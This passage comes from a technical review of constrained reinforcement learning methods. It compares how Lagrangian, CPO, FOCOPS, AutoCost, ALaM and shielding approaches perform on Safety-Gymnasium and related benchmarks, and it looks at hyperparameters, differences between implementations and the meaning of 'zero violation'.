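Ji and colleagues call Lagrangian methods dependable but say that their effectiveness depends heavily on the settings. They explain the settings they used in SafePO.

| Setting | Value | If too high | If too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value of λ | 0.001 | Exploration is safer, but the agent may not complete the task | The agent is slower to look for safe policies |
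| Learning rate of λ | 0.035 | λ swings too much and converges slowly | λ converges slowly and training suffers |
| K_P | 0.1 | λ oscillates and performance drops | λ changes too slowly |
| K_I | 0.01 | λ reacts too strongly to old errors | Not discussed |
| K_D | 0.01 | λ reacts to noise and may become unstable | λ may respond too slowly or inaccurately |

This advice covers which way to adjust the settings but gives no safe ranges. The warning about K_P fits the earlier point that the proportional term damps the swings but also passes noise on to λ. With the same noise as in that example and SafePO's batches of 20 episodes, λ would jump by about 0.7 at a K_P of 0.1 and by about 7 at a K_P of 1.

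Copying a published hyperparameter value is also risky because its effect depends on the implementation. With SafePO's Adam updates, a learning rate of 0.035 changes λ by about 0.035 per update. With plain gradient steps, the same learning rate changes λ by 0.175 when the cost is 5 over the limit and by 10.5 when it is 300 over. For multi-agent PPO-Lagrangian, Ji and colleagues used plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.78.

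The multiplier λ in A-Lag is just as specific to its task. At test time, A-Lag multiplies a trained policy's probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost. Kwon and colleagues tried eight fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the largest one up to which the return stayed above 75% of the return at λ = 0.

| Task | Largest usable λ |
|---|---|
| DarkRoom (a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles) | 1 |
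| CarGoal | 10 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 10 |
| PointGoal | 30 |
| Ant velocity | 30 |

The largest usable value varies by a factor of 30 across tasks, even after the costs on each task were divided by their standard deviation. It differs by a factor of three between PointGoal and CarGoal, although these tasks differ mainly in the robot.

These numbers don't carry over to PPO-Lagrangian, where λ weights the cost during training and so changes what the policy learns. But a λ that adjusts itself still seems to need tuning. A-Lag updates λ after every episode, but the user has to choose an upper bound for each task from a sweep like this one, and the bound also sets the size of the updates. A-Lag had a lower average cost than a well-chosen fixed λ on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, Ant, its cost and return were both higher.

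### The same algorithm in different code

To check their library, SafePO, Ji and colleagues compared its versions of four constrained methods with other public versions on the same 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The other versions came from Safety Starter Agents (which OpenAI released with Safety Gym), Gronauer's RL-Safety-Algorithms, and the original FOCOPS code. Each table cell gives the final cost as a multiple of the limit and, in brackets, the return as a share of plain PPO's.

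| Method and code | CarButton1 | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 | PointGoal1 | Velocity tasks within the limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, SafePO | 1.75 (0.08) | 1.63 (0.78) | 1.61 (0.12) | 1.10 (0.78) | 6 |
| CPO, OpenAI | 3.65 (0.34) | 2.49 (0.94) | 3.01 (0.70) | 1.99 (0.81) | 3 |
| CPO, Gronauer | 3.30 (−0.06) | 1.25 (0.46) | 3.25 (0.03) | 2.05 (0.28) | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, SafePO | 1.08 (−0.04) | 1.09 (0.82) | 1.29 (0.27) | 0.91 (0.72) | 4 |
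| TRPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI | 0.78 (0.02) | 1.04 (0.72) | 0.92 (0.21) | 0.94 (0.65) | 4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Gronauer | 0.63 (−0.05) | 0.91 (0.72) | 0.87 (0.04) | 0.72 (0.33) | 4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO | 0.47 (0.01) | 0.39 (0.43) | 1.32 (0.22) | 1.50 (0.47) | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI | 0.67 (0.02) | 0.52 (0.52) | 0.96 (0.17) | 0.77 (0.66) | 4 |
| FOCOPS, SafePO | 1.21 (0.04) | 0.93 (0.52) | 1.53 (0.25) | 1.32 (0.56) | 5 |
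| FOCOPS, original | 6.02 (0.53) | 2.45 (0.79) | 3.74 (0.70) | 1.53 (0.81) | 6 |

The biggest gap between implementations is for FOCOPS on CarButton1. The original code ended at about 150 unsafe steps per episode with half of plain PPO's return, while SafePO's version ended at about 30 with almost no return. These results lead to opposite conclusions about whether FOCOPS favours return or safety.

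With three seeds, some of the differences must be due to chance, but chance is less plausible when the difference goes the same way on every task. On all four navigation tasks, FOCOPS had a higher cost in its original code than in SafePO, and CPO had a higher cost in OpenAI's code than in SafePO. The SafePO team says it implemented each algorithm strictly according to its paper and checked the code line by line against well-known versions. Faithful implementations can therefore still give different results, probably because of details that the papers leave open and settings such as network size. SafePO uses two layers of 64 units for most robots and 256 for Ant and Doggo, while Spoor and colleagues used 512.

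PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on PointGoal1, a widely used result, also differs between codebases. It meets the limit in OpenAI's code (about 19) and the CSPO experiments (22.0), but exceeds it in the OmniSafe preprint (25.8), SafePO (37.6) and the runs by Spoor and colleagues (somewhere above 25).

### Which rankings survive

CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four navigation tasks in all three libraries, and its cost was higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's in each of those 12 comparisons. If the methods were equally safe, CPO would have the higher cost in all 12 about once in 4,000 tries. These results agree with those on Safety Gym and in the OmniSafe preprint.

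The trade of safety for return that Ray and colleagues reported for CPO comes partly from their implementation. In OpenAI's code, CPO earned more return than TRPO-Lagrangian on all four tasks, as it did on Safety Gym. In Gronauer's code, it earned less return on all four and was also less safe.

PPO-Lagrangian met the constraint on the most tasks in both libraries that include it, with 7 of the 10 in SafePO and 8 in OpenAI's code. It led the next-best method by only one task in each library, so these results are weaker evidence for ranking it first than they appear.

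Whether FOCOPS or CPO is safer depends on the implementation. On CarButton1, SafePO's FOCOPS is safer than SafePO's CPO, but the original FOCOPS had a higher cost than any of the three versions of CPO. This weakens the case that removing CPO's Taylor approximations makes a method safer.

The finding that velocity tasks are easier than navigation tasks also depends on the code used. In SafePO, the two Lagrangian methods met the limit in 9 of 12 velocity results but only 3 of 8 navigation results. In the other two libraries combined, they met it in 12 of 18 velocity results and 11 of 12 navigation results. Four navigation tasks are a small sample, but SafePO's settings may cause much of the Lagrangian methods' trouble with navigation in the Safety-Gymnasium tables. These settings may also help explain why Lagrangian results look better in Safety Gym than in Safety-Gymnasium. The change of robots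 is probably not the main reason, because OpenAI's code still did well on Safety-Gymnasium's robots.

Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO outperforms or matches the other libraries. Their summary score is the average normalised return divided by the average normalised cost, so a method scores higher for lowering its cost far below the limit, although a constrained problem only requires staying within it. For TRPO-Lagrangian, SafePO's version has the highest score, at 0.51, compared with 0.46 for Gronauer's and 0.40 for OpenAI's. But it stays within the limit on the fewest tasks, 5 of 10, compared with 8 for Gronauer's and 7 for OpenAI's.

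### What a sound comparison would report

A sound comparison would give the final cost of every run and the number of runs that violated the limit, so that readers could see whether an average of 25 comes from ten runs near 25 or from nine near 15 and one at 115. Spoor and colleagues published averages with standard deviations and offer the training curves of individual seeds on request.

It would also separate how often a policy exceeds the limit from how far, as Kwon and colleagues recommend. The average excess per episode is the violation rate times the average overshoot of violating episodes. On the Ant task, A-Lag violated its budget about half as often as Safe AD (18.4% against 35.6%) but overshot by about 12 each time, compared with about 6 for Safe AD. The average excess was therefore about 2.2 for both. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD but exceeded its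 budget more often.

Researchers should decide in advance how they will choose which policy from a training run to evaluate. Spoor's group raises the option of keeping the best policy from any point in training, since Lagrangian methods do not guarantee that the cost limit holds throughout. This is reasonable for a policy trained in simulation, but the cost measured during selection is biased downwards, for the same reason that SAC-Lag underestimates the cost of the actions it selects. Researchers should therefore run new test episodes with the chosen policy before reporting its cost.

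Researchers tend to tune settings only for the method they invented, so each method should get the same number of tuning runs, on tasks or layouts that the final test doesn't use. Kwon and colleagues did part of this by choosing λ's upper bound on training tasks and reporting results on separate test tasks. Running the most important baseline in a second library would show whether its weakness comes from the algorithm or from one implementation.

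Computing time is a weak excuse for small experiments. The runs by Spoor and colleagues took about 23 core-hours each for 35 million steps, so a 10-million-step run should take about 6.6. At that rate, testing all eight constrained methods from Safety-Gymnasium on all 46 single-agent tasks, with ten seeds and two cost limits, would take 7,360 runs and about 48,000 core-hours, less than the 57,000 their study used. The total could be higher because the four-legged robots may be slower to simulate.

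## How often unsafe steps almost disappear

A robot that complies with a limit of 25 can still take 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000-step episode. Several papers aim for fewer and claim "zero violation", but they use the phrase for two different results.

### Two meanings of zero violation

Some papers say a policy has zero violation when it satisfies its constraint, however many unsafe steps the constraint allows. The normalised violation of Ray and colleagues works this way, since a policy with a cost of 24.9 scores 0. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) also uses the phrase this way. Its constraint caps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, at up to 5% in the main tests, so an agent that reaches one in 1 episode out of 20 can have no constraint violations.

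Other papers use "zero violation" to mean that the unsafe steps themselves disappear. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) uses it for an average episodic cost of 0, and points out that limiting the average to exactly zero amounts to requiring safety in every state. Cost is never negative, so the average can be 0 only if practically every step of every episode is safe. Any higher limit allows some unsafe steps.

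The near-zero standard of at most one unsafe step per episode is much closer to the second meaning. It is 25 times as strict as the usual limit but still allows rare bad episodes.

### Near-zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues do not report how many policies were this safe, so the counts below come from their table of 46 single-agent tasks, comparing each final cost with 1 and each return with plain PPO's. The counts again leave out RCPO on PointPush2 and PID on PointGoal2, so either method's count could be one higher.

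| Method | Tasks with a cost of 1 or less (of 46) | Of these, tasks with more than a fifth of PPO's return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11 | 1 |
| PCPO | 8 | 2 |
| PID | 7 | 1 |
| RCPO | 6 | 2 |
| CPO | 5 | 2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 4 | 1 |
| CUP | 2 | 0 |

PPO-Lagrangian reached near-zero cost most often, but only one of its 11 results kept much of PPO's return. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, it earned 43% of PPO's return at a cost of 0, compared with 933 for PPO. On the other ten tasks, it earned at most 13% of PPO's return, and its return was negative on two.

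CPO had fewer near-zero results, but two were useful by this measure. It earned 71% of PPO's return with a cost of 0.22 on the Humanoid velocity task, and 46% with a cost of 0 on DoggoPush1.

Across all eight methods, 47 of 366 results had a cost near zero, and 41 of those were navigation results for the two four-legged robots, Ant and Doggo. These robots have to learn to walk before they can run into anything, so a policy that never learns to walk takes very few unsafe steps. Point and Car move as soon as their motors turn, and none of their 126 results was near zero, with the lowest cost at 6.6.

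Only ten of the 47 near-zero results kept more than a fifth of PPO's return. Four were on velocity tasks, where a robot can run just below the speed limit for a whole episode. The other six were on AntPush1, DoggoPush1 and DoggoPush2. Plain PPO's return on these three Push tasks was below 1, compared with 10 to 86 on the Goal tasks, so a fifth of it is very little. On the Goal, Button and Circle tasks, no near-zero policy earned more than 5% of PPO's return.

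Every run had a cost limit of 25, so the counts do not show what the methods could achieve with a limit near zero. A Lagrangian method lowers λ whenever the cost is under the limit. If extra unsafe steps would increase return, a method that works as intended should end near 25. A final cost of 0 often means that the agent has not learned the task well enough to gain from taking risks.

The multi-agent results were better. Multi-agent PPO-Lagrangian had a near-zero cost on six of the eight velocity tasks, where it earned 28% to 60% of the return of its unconstrained counterpart. Multi-agent CPO had a near-zero cost on one task. The multi-agent Lagrangian runs used a much higher learning rate for λ, which may have pushed the cost further below the limit than necessary, but Ji and colleagues did not test this.

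A measured cost of 0 is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a short test can miss rare accidents. Judging by their decimals, many costs in the table appear to be averages over only 20 or 30 episodes.

### Setting the limit to zero or below

The simplest way to ask for no unsafe steps is to set the cost limit to zero, but this does not always work. When He and colleagues trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym with a limit of 0.5, the average cost fell to about 0.5. With a limit of 0, neither method reached zero cost, even after training converged.

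These costs are on a different scale from the benchmark's. In the hazard environments, He and colleagues set the cost of an unsafe step to the robot's depth inside a circle, instead of 1. If the circles had a radius of 0.2, each unsafe step would cost at most 0.2, so an episodic cost of 0.5 would take at least three unsafe steps. On both scales, a cost of exactly 0 means there were no unsafe steps.

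They then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero cost at a limit of −0.1 and reached it at −1.0, but lost a lot of return. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

He and colleagues explain that a negative limit forces CPO into its most conservative kind of update, which is based only on the constraint. At each update, CPO computes the excess cost c = J_C − d. With a limit of 0 and no unsafe steps in the latest batch, c is 0, so CPO can increase reward as long as the predicted cost does not rise. Errors in that prediction can lead the robot back into a hazard. With a limit of −1.0, c is at least 1 even for a perfectly safe policy, so CPO always treats the constraint as violated.

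The size of the negative limit matters because CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward, only when no step inside the trust region can bring the predicted cost down to the limit. In the two-parameter example, one update can move the parameters by at most 0.141. From a cost of 0, the predicted cost can reach −0.1 if the cost gradient's length is at least 0.7, but reaching −1.0 requires a length of at least 7. The gradient is probably small when the policy is already nearly safe, so with a limit of −1.0, CPO would take a recovery step at almost every update. With a limit of −0.1, some updates would still improve the return.

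In PPO-Lagrangian, the limit affects the policy only through λ. With a limit of zero, the excess cost is never negative, so λ rises after every batch with an unsafe step and never falls. Each update adds the excess times the learning rate K_I, so lowering the limit to −1.0 adds another K_I to λ at each update. With K_I = 0.01, this adds 3.3 over 333 updates. If λ would otherwise have reached 10, it reaches 13.3, and the weight on the cost, λ/(1 + λ), is 0.93 rather than 0.91. A limit of −0.1 adds a tenth as much to λ. He and colleagues also write that a negative limit applies roughly the same penalty at each update as a limit of zero.

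A weight of 0.91 on the cost is not enough to eliminate unsafe steps, because even a very high λ has little effect once the robot stops entering hazards and the cost advantage fades.

### Changing the cost instead of the limit

He and colleagues therefore changed the cost function. Their first attempt charges the robot for every step that brings it closer to the nearest hazard or obstacle:

c_t = max(δ_{t−1} − δ_t, 0)

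where δ_t is the distance to the nearest one at step t. The robot now receives a signal long before it does anything unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no unsafe steps and a satisfactory return. CPO quickly reached zero, but its return suffered. The two methods can thus need different cost functions.

The maximum in this formula is essential. Without it, a step away from the hazard earns a negative cost, and neither method got the true cost down to zero. He and colleagues attribute the failure to these negative costs, which make the zero limit meaningless in most situations. A short calculation shows how badly it can go wrong. If the costs are not discounted, their sum over an episode is

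(δ_0 − δ_1) + (δ_1 − δ_2) + … + (δ_{T−1} − δ_T) = δ_0 − δ_T

The total cost depends only on where the robot starts and ends. A robot could drive through a hazard and still have a negative total cost if it finished further from the nearest hazard than it started.

In a third version, the cost was 1 for each step that did not move the robot further away, and 0 otherwise. CPO reached zero unsafe steps and PPO-Lagrangian came close, but both earned very poor returns.

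AutoCost, their proposed method, searches for a cost function automatically. It keeps the original cost and adds the output of a small neural network, whose input is the robot's eight distance-sensor readings for hazards or pillars. The network has only 41 parameters, and its output is always positive. The search works like selective breeding:

1. The program creates 50 networks with random parameters.
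2. It trains one CPO agent and one PPO-Lagrangian agent with each network, using a limit of zero.
3. It ranks the networks by the true cost of the resulting policies and keeps the best five. If more than five reach zero, it keeps those with the highest return.
4. It makes random changes to the survivors' parameters to produce the next generation, and repeats from step 2.

He et al. ran the search on one task, in which the Point robot drives to goals among hazards. They then tested the best network with five seeds on that task and five unseen ones. In three of the unseen tasks, the Point robot had to push a box, avoid pillars, or do both. The other two used the Car and Doggo robots.

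With the extra cost, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian reached zero unsafe steps on all four Point tasks and the Car task. Neither reached zero on the Point tasks without it. On Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, and CPO earned no meaningful return with or without the extra cost.

The returns are comparable to those of the ordinary methods according to the paper's abstract, but according to its results section, the extra cost lowered the return of both. The environments are also simpler than most of the Safety Gym benchmark, because each contains only one type of obstacle.

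The learned cost is high just outside the hazard as well as inside it, which in effect widens the danger zone. When He and colleagues tried hand-made margins of several widths instead, one three times the basic size also eliminated unsafe steps. The agent's return was much lower than with the learned cost, perhaps because the search had favoured networks with high returns.

The combined cost could never fall to the limit of zero because the network's output is always positive. PPO-Lagrangian's λ therefore keeps rising and CPO's constraint stays violated, as with a negative limit. But the learned cost also varies with the robot's position, so the agent can learn from it where to be careful.

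AutoCost's result of zero violations applies only to policies that have finished training, and finding them takes a great deal of unsafe training. Each generation of the search trains 100 agents, all of which learn about hazards partly by driving into them. The search took 54 hours, compared with about 4 for one ordinary experiment.

### Safety in each state

A single λ puts the same weight on cost in every state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, this usually makes a policy too cautious in safe areas and not cautious enough near hazards. Its method, ALaM, replaces λ with a neural network that gives each robot state x its own multiplier λ(x).

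ALaM also replaces the limit on the whole episode with a limit in every state. F(x) is the expected discounted cost from state x onwards, and the strict version of the constraint requires F(x) ≤ 0. After each round of policy updates, the program computes a target for the multiplier:

target = max(λ(x) + ρF(x), 0)

where ρ is the strength of a quadratic penalty like APPO's. It then trains the network to match the target. Since F(x) cannot be negative, λ(x) could never fall under the strict constraint. The experiments instead allow F(x) to be as high as 0.1, to avoid overly cautious policies. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is unsafe on a steady fraction p of its steps has F = 100p. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore allows unsafe behaviour on 0.1% of steps, or one step per 1,000-step episode, which is the near-zero standard.

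Earlier multiplier networks were unstable. The paper gives two reasons:

- Neural networks generalise, so a higher multiplier at a hazard also raises the multipliers in the safe areas around it.
- As the policy changes, the robot visits different states, and the network forgets what it learned about hazards that the robot no longer encounters.

The experiments combined ALaM with the off-policy method SAC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks covering Goal, Button, Circle and Velocity, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. On the Button tasks, each competing method either violated the constraint badly or became too cautious to earn much reward. ALaM reportedly learned safe policies with high returns on all the tasks. A version that updated the network with ordinary gradient steps and no fixed target oscillated more and did worse on both cost and return.

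These results do not show that ALaM reaches near-zero cost. The paper reports costs as learning curves and as scores rescaled on each task so that the safest method gets the best possible score. A method could get that score with 20 unsafe steps per episode if the others had more. The convergence proof also assumes that the return is concave in the policy and the expected cost is convex, which is not generally true of neural network policies.

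ALaM and Sauté need no information beyond the usual cost signal. Sauté aims to keep every episode within its cost budget, not just the average. In the OmniSafe preprint, Sauté's costs on the velocity tasks met the limit of 25 but were still well above zero.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) claim nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium for *SafeDreamer*. The method trains a network, called a world model, to predict the results of the robot's actions, so the agent can practise on predicted experience as well as real steps. Most of the team also worked on Safety-Gymnasium, so another group needs to confirm the claim.

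Other methods replace an unsafe action with a safe one before the robot carries it out. These usually require a model of how the robot moves, or other prior knowledge, according to He and colleagues. One of them, ISSA, guarantees zero unsafe steps even during training, but only if it can perfectly predict what each action will do over the next step.

### Shielding in small discrete tasks

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show what such knowledge makes possible. Their shield limits the agent's actions so that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen bound, both during and after training. To build it, the program must know the probability of every move that matters for safety. It then works as follows:

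1. For each state, the program computes a slightly pessimistic estimate of the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.
2. The agent starts each episode with a risk budget equal to the bound.
3. Whenever the agent acts, it divides its budget among the states that the action could lead to. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, cannot exceed the old one. No state can receive less than its own lowest achievable risk.
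4. Ordinary PPO then learns the task within these rules.

Suppose the budget is 0.05, and an action leads to a safe area with probability 0.9 and to a cliff edge with probability 0.1. If the lowest achievable risk at the edge is 0.3, the action uses at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of the budget, so the shield allows it. If that risk is 0.6, the action uses at least 0.06, so the agent can choose it only some of the time, mixed with a safer action.

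The tests used small environments with discrete states, including grids with bombs or lava, a data-streaming problem, and a version of Pacman with over 100,000 states. PPO with the shield stayed within the bounds, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.05, throughout training. The OmniSafe versions of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint but earned much less reward in every environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these two methods converge slowly when the safety requirement is very strict.

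Sampling noise probably contributed. In the lava tasks, an episode lasted up to 600 steps and each update used 2,048 steps, so a batch could contain as few as three or four episodes. With a bound of 0.01, most batches from a compliant policy would contain no accidents. A single accident in a batch that small would produce an estimated risk of about 0.3, 30 times the bound.

Because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian struggled with strict bounds, the team also tested them with a bound of 0.5, which an agent would meet even if it walked into lava in half of its episodes. With three runs per method, neither method converged within a million steps on four of the tasks. On the two simplest, a 9 × 9 grid with bombs and the streaming problem, CPO found the best policy and stayed roughly within the bound, but took much longer than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge on either task, which the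 team attributed to the slow adjustment of λ.

The settings may explain much of PPO-Lagrangian's failure. Every run started λ at 10, which puts only 9% of the weight on reward. The further tests used 20,000 steps per update, so a million steps allowed only 50 updates. If λ moved by 0.035 per update, as in SafePO, it would still have been above 8 at the end. SafePO starts λ at 0.001, which might have given a quite different result.

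The shield is hard to apply to Safety Gym, where robots move through continuous space and the layout changes every episode. Even for one fixed layout, dividing the Point robot's two coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate into 20 values each would give 3.2 million states, about 30 times as many as in the Pacman test. The program would also need the probability of every move between those states.
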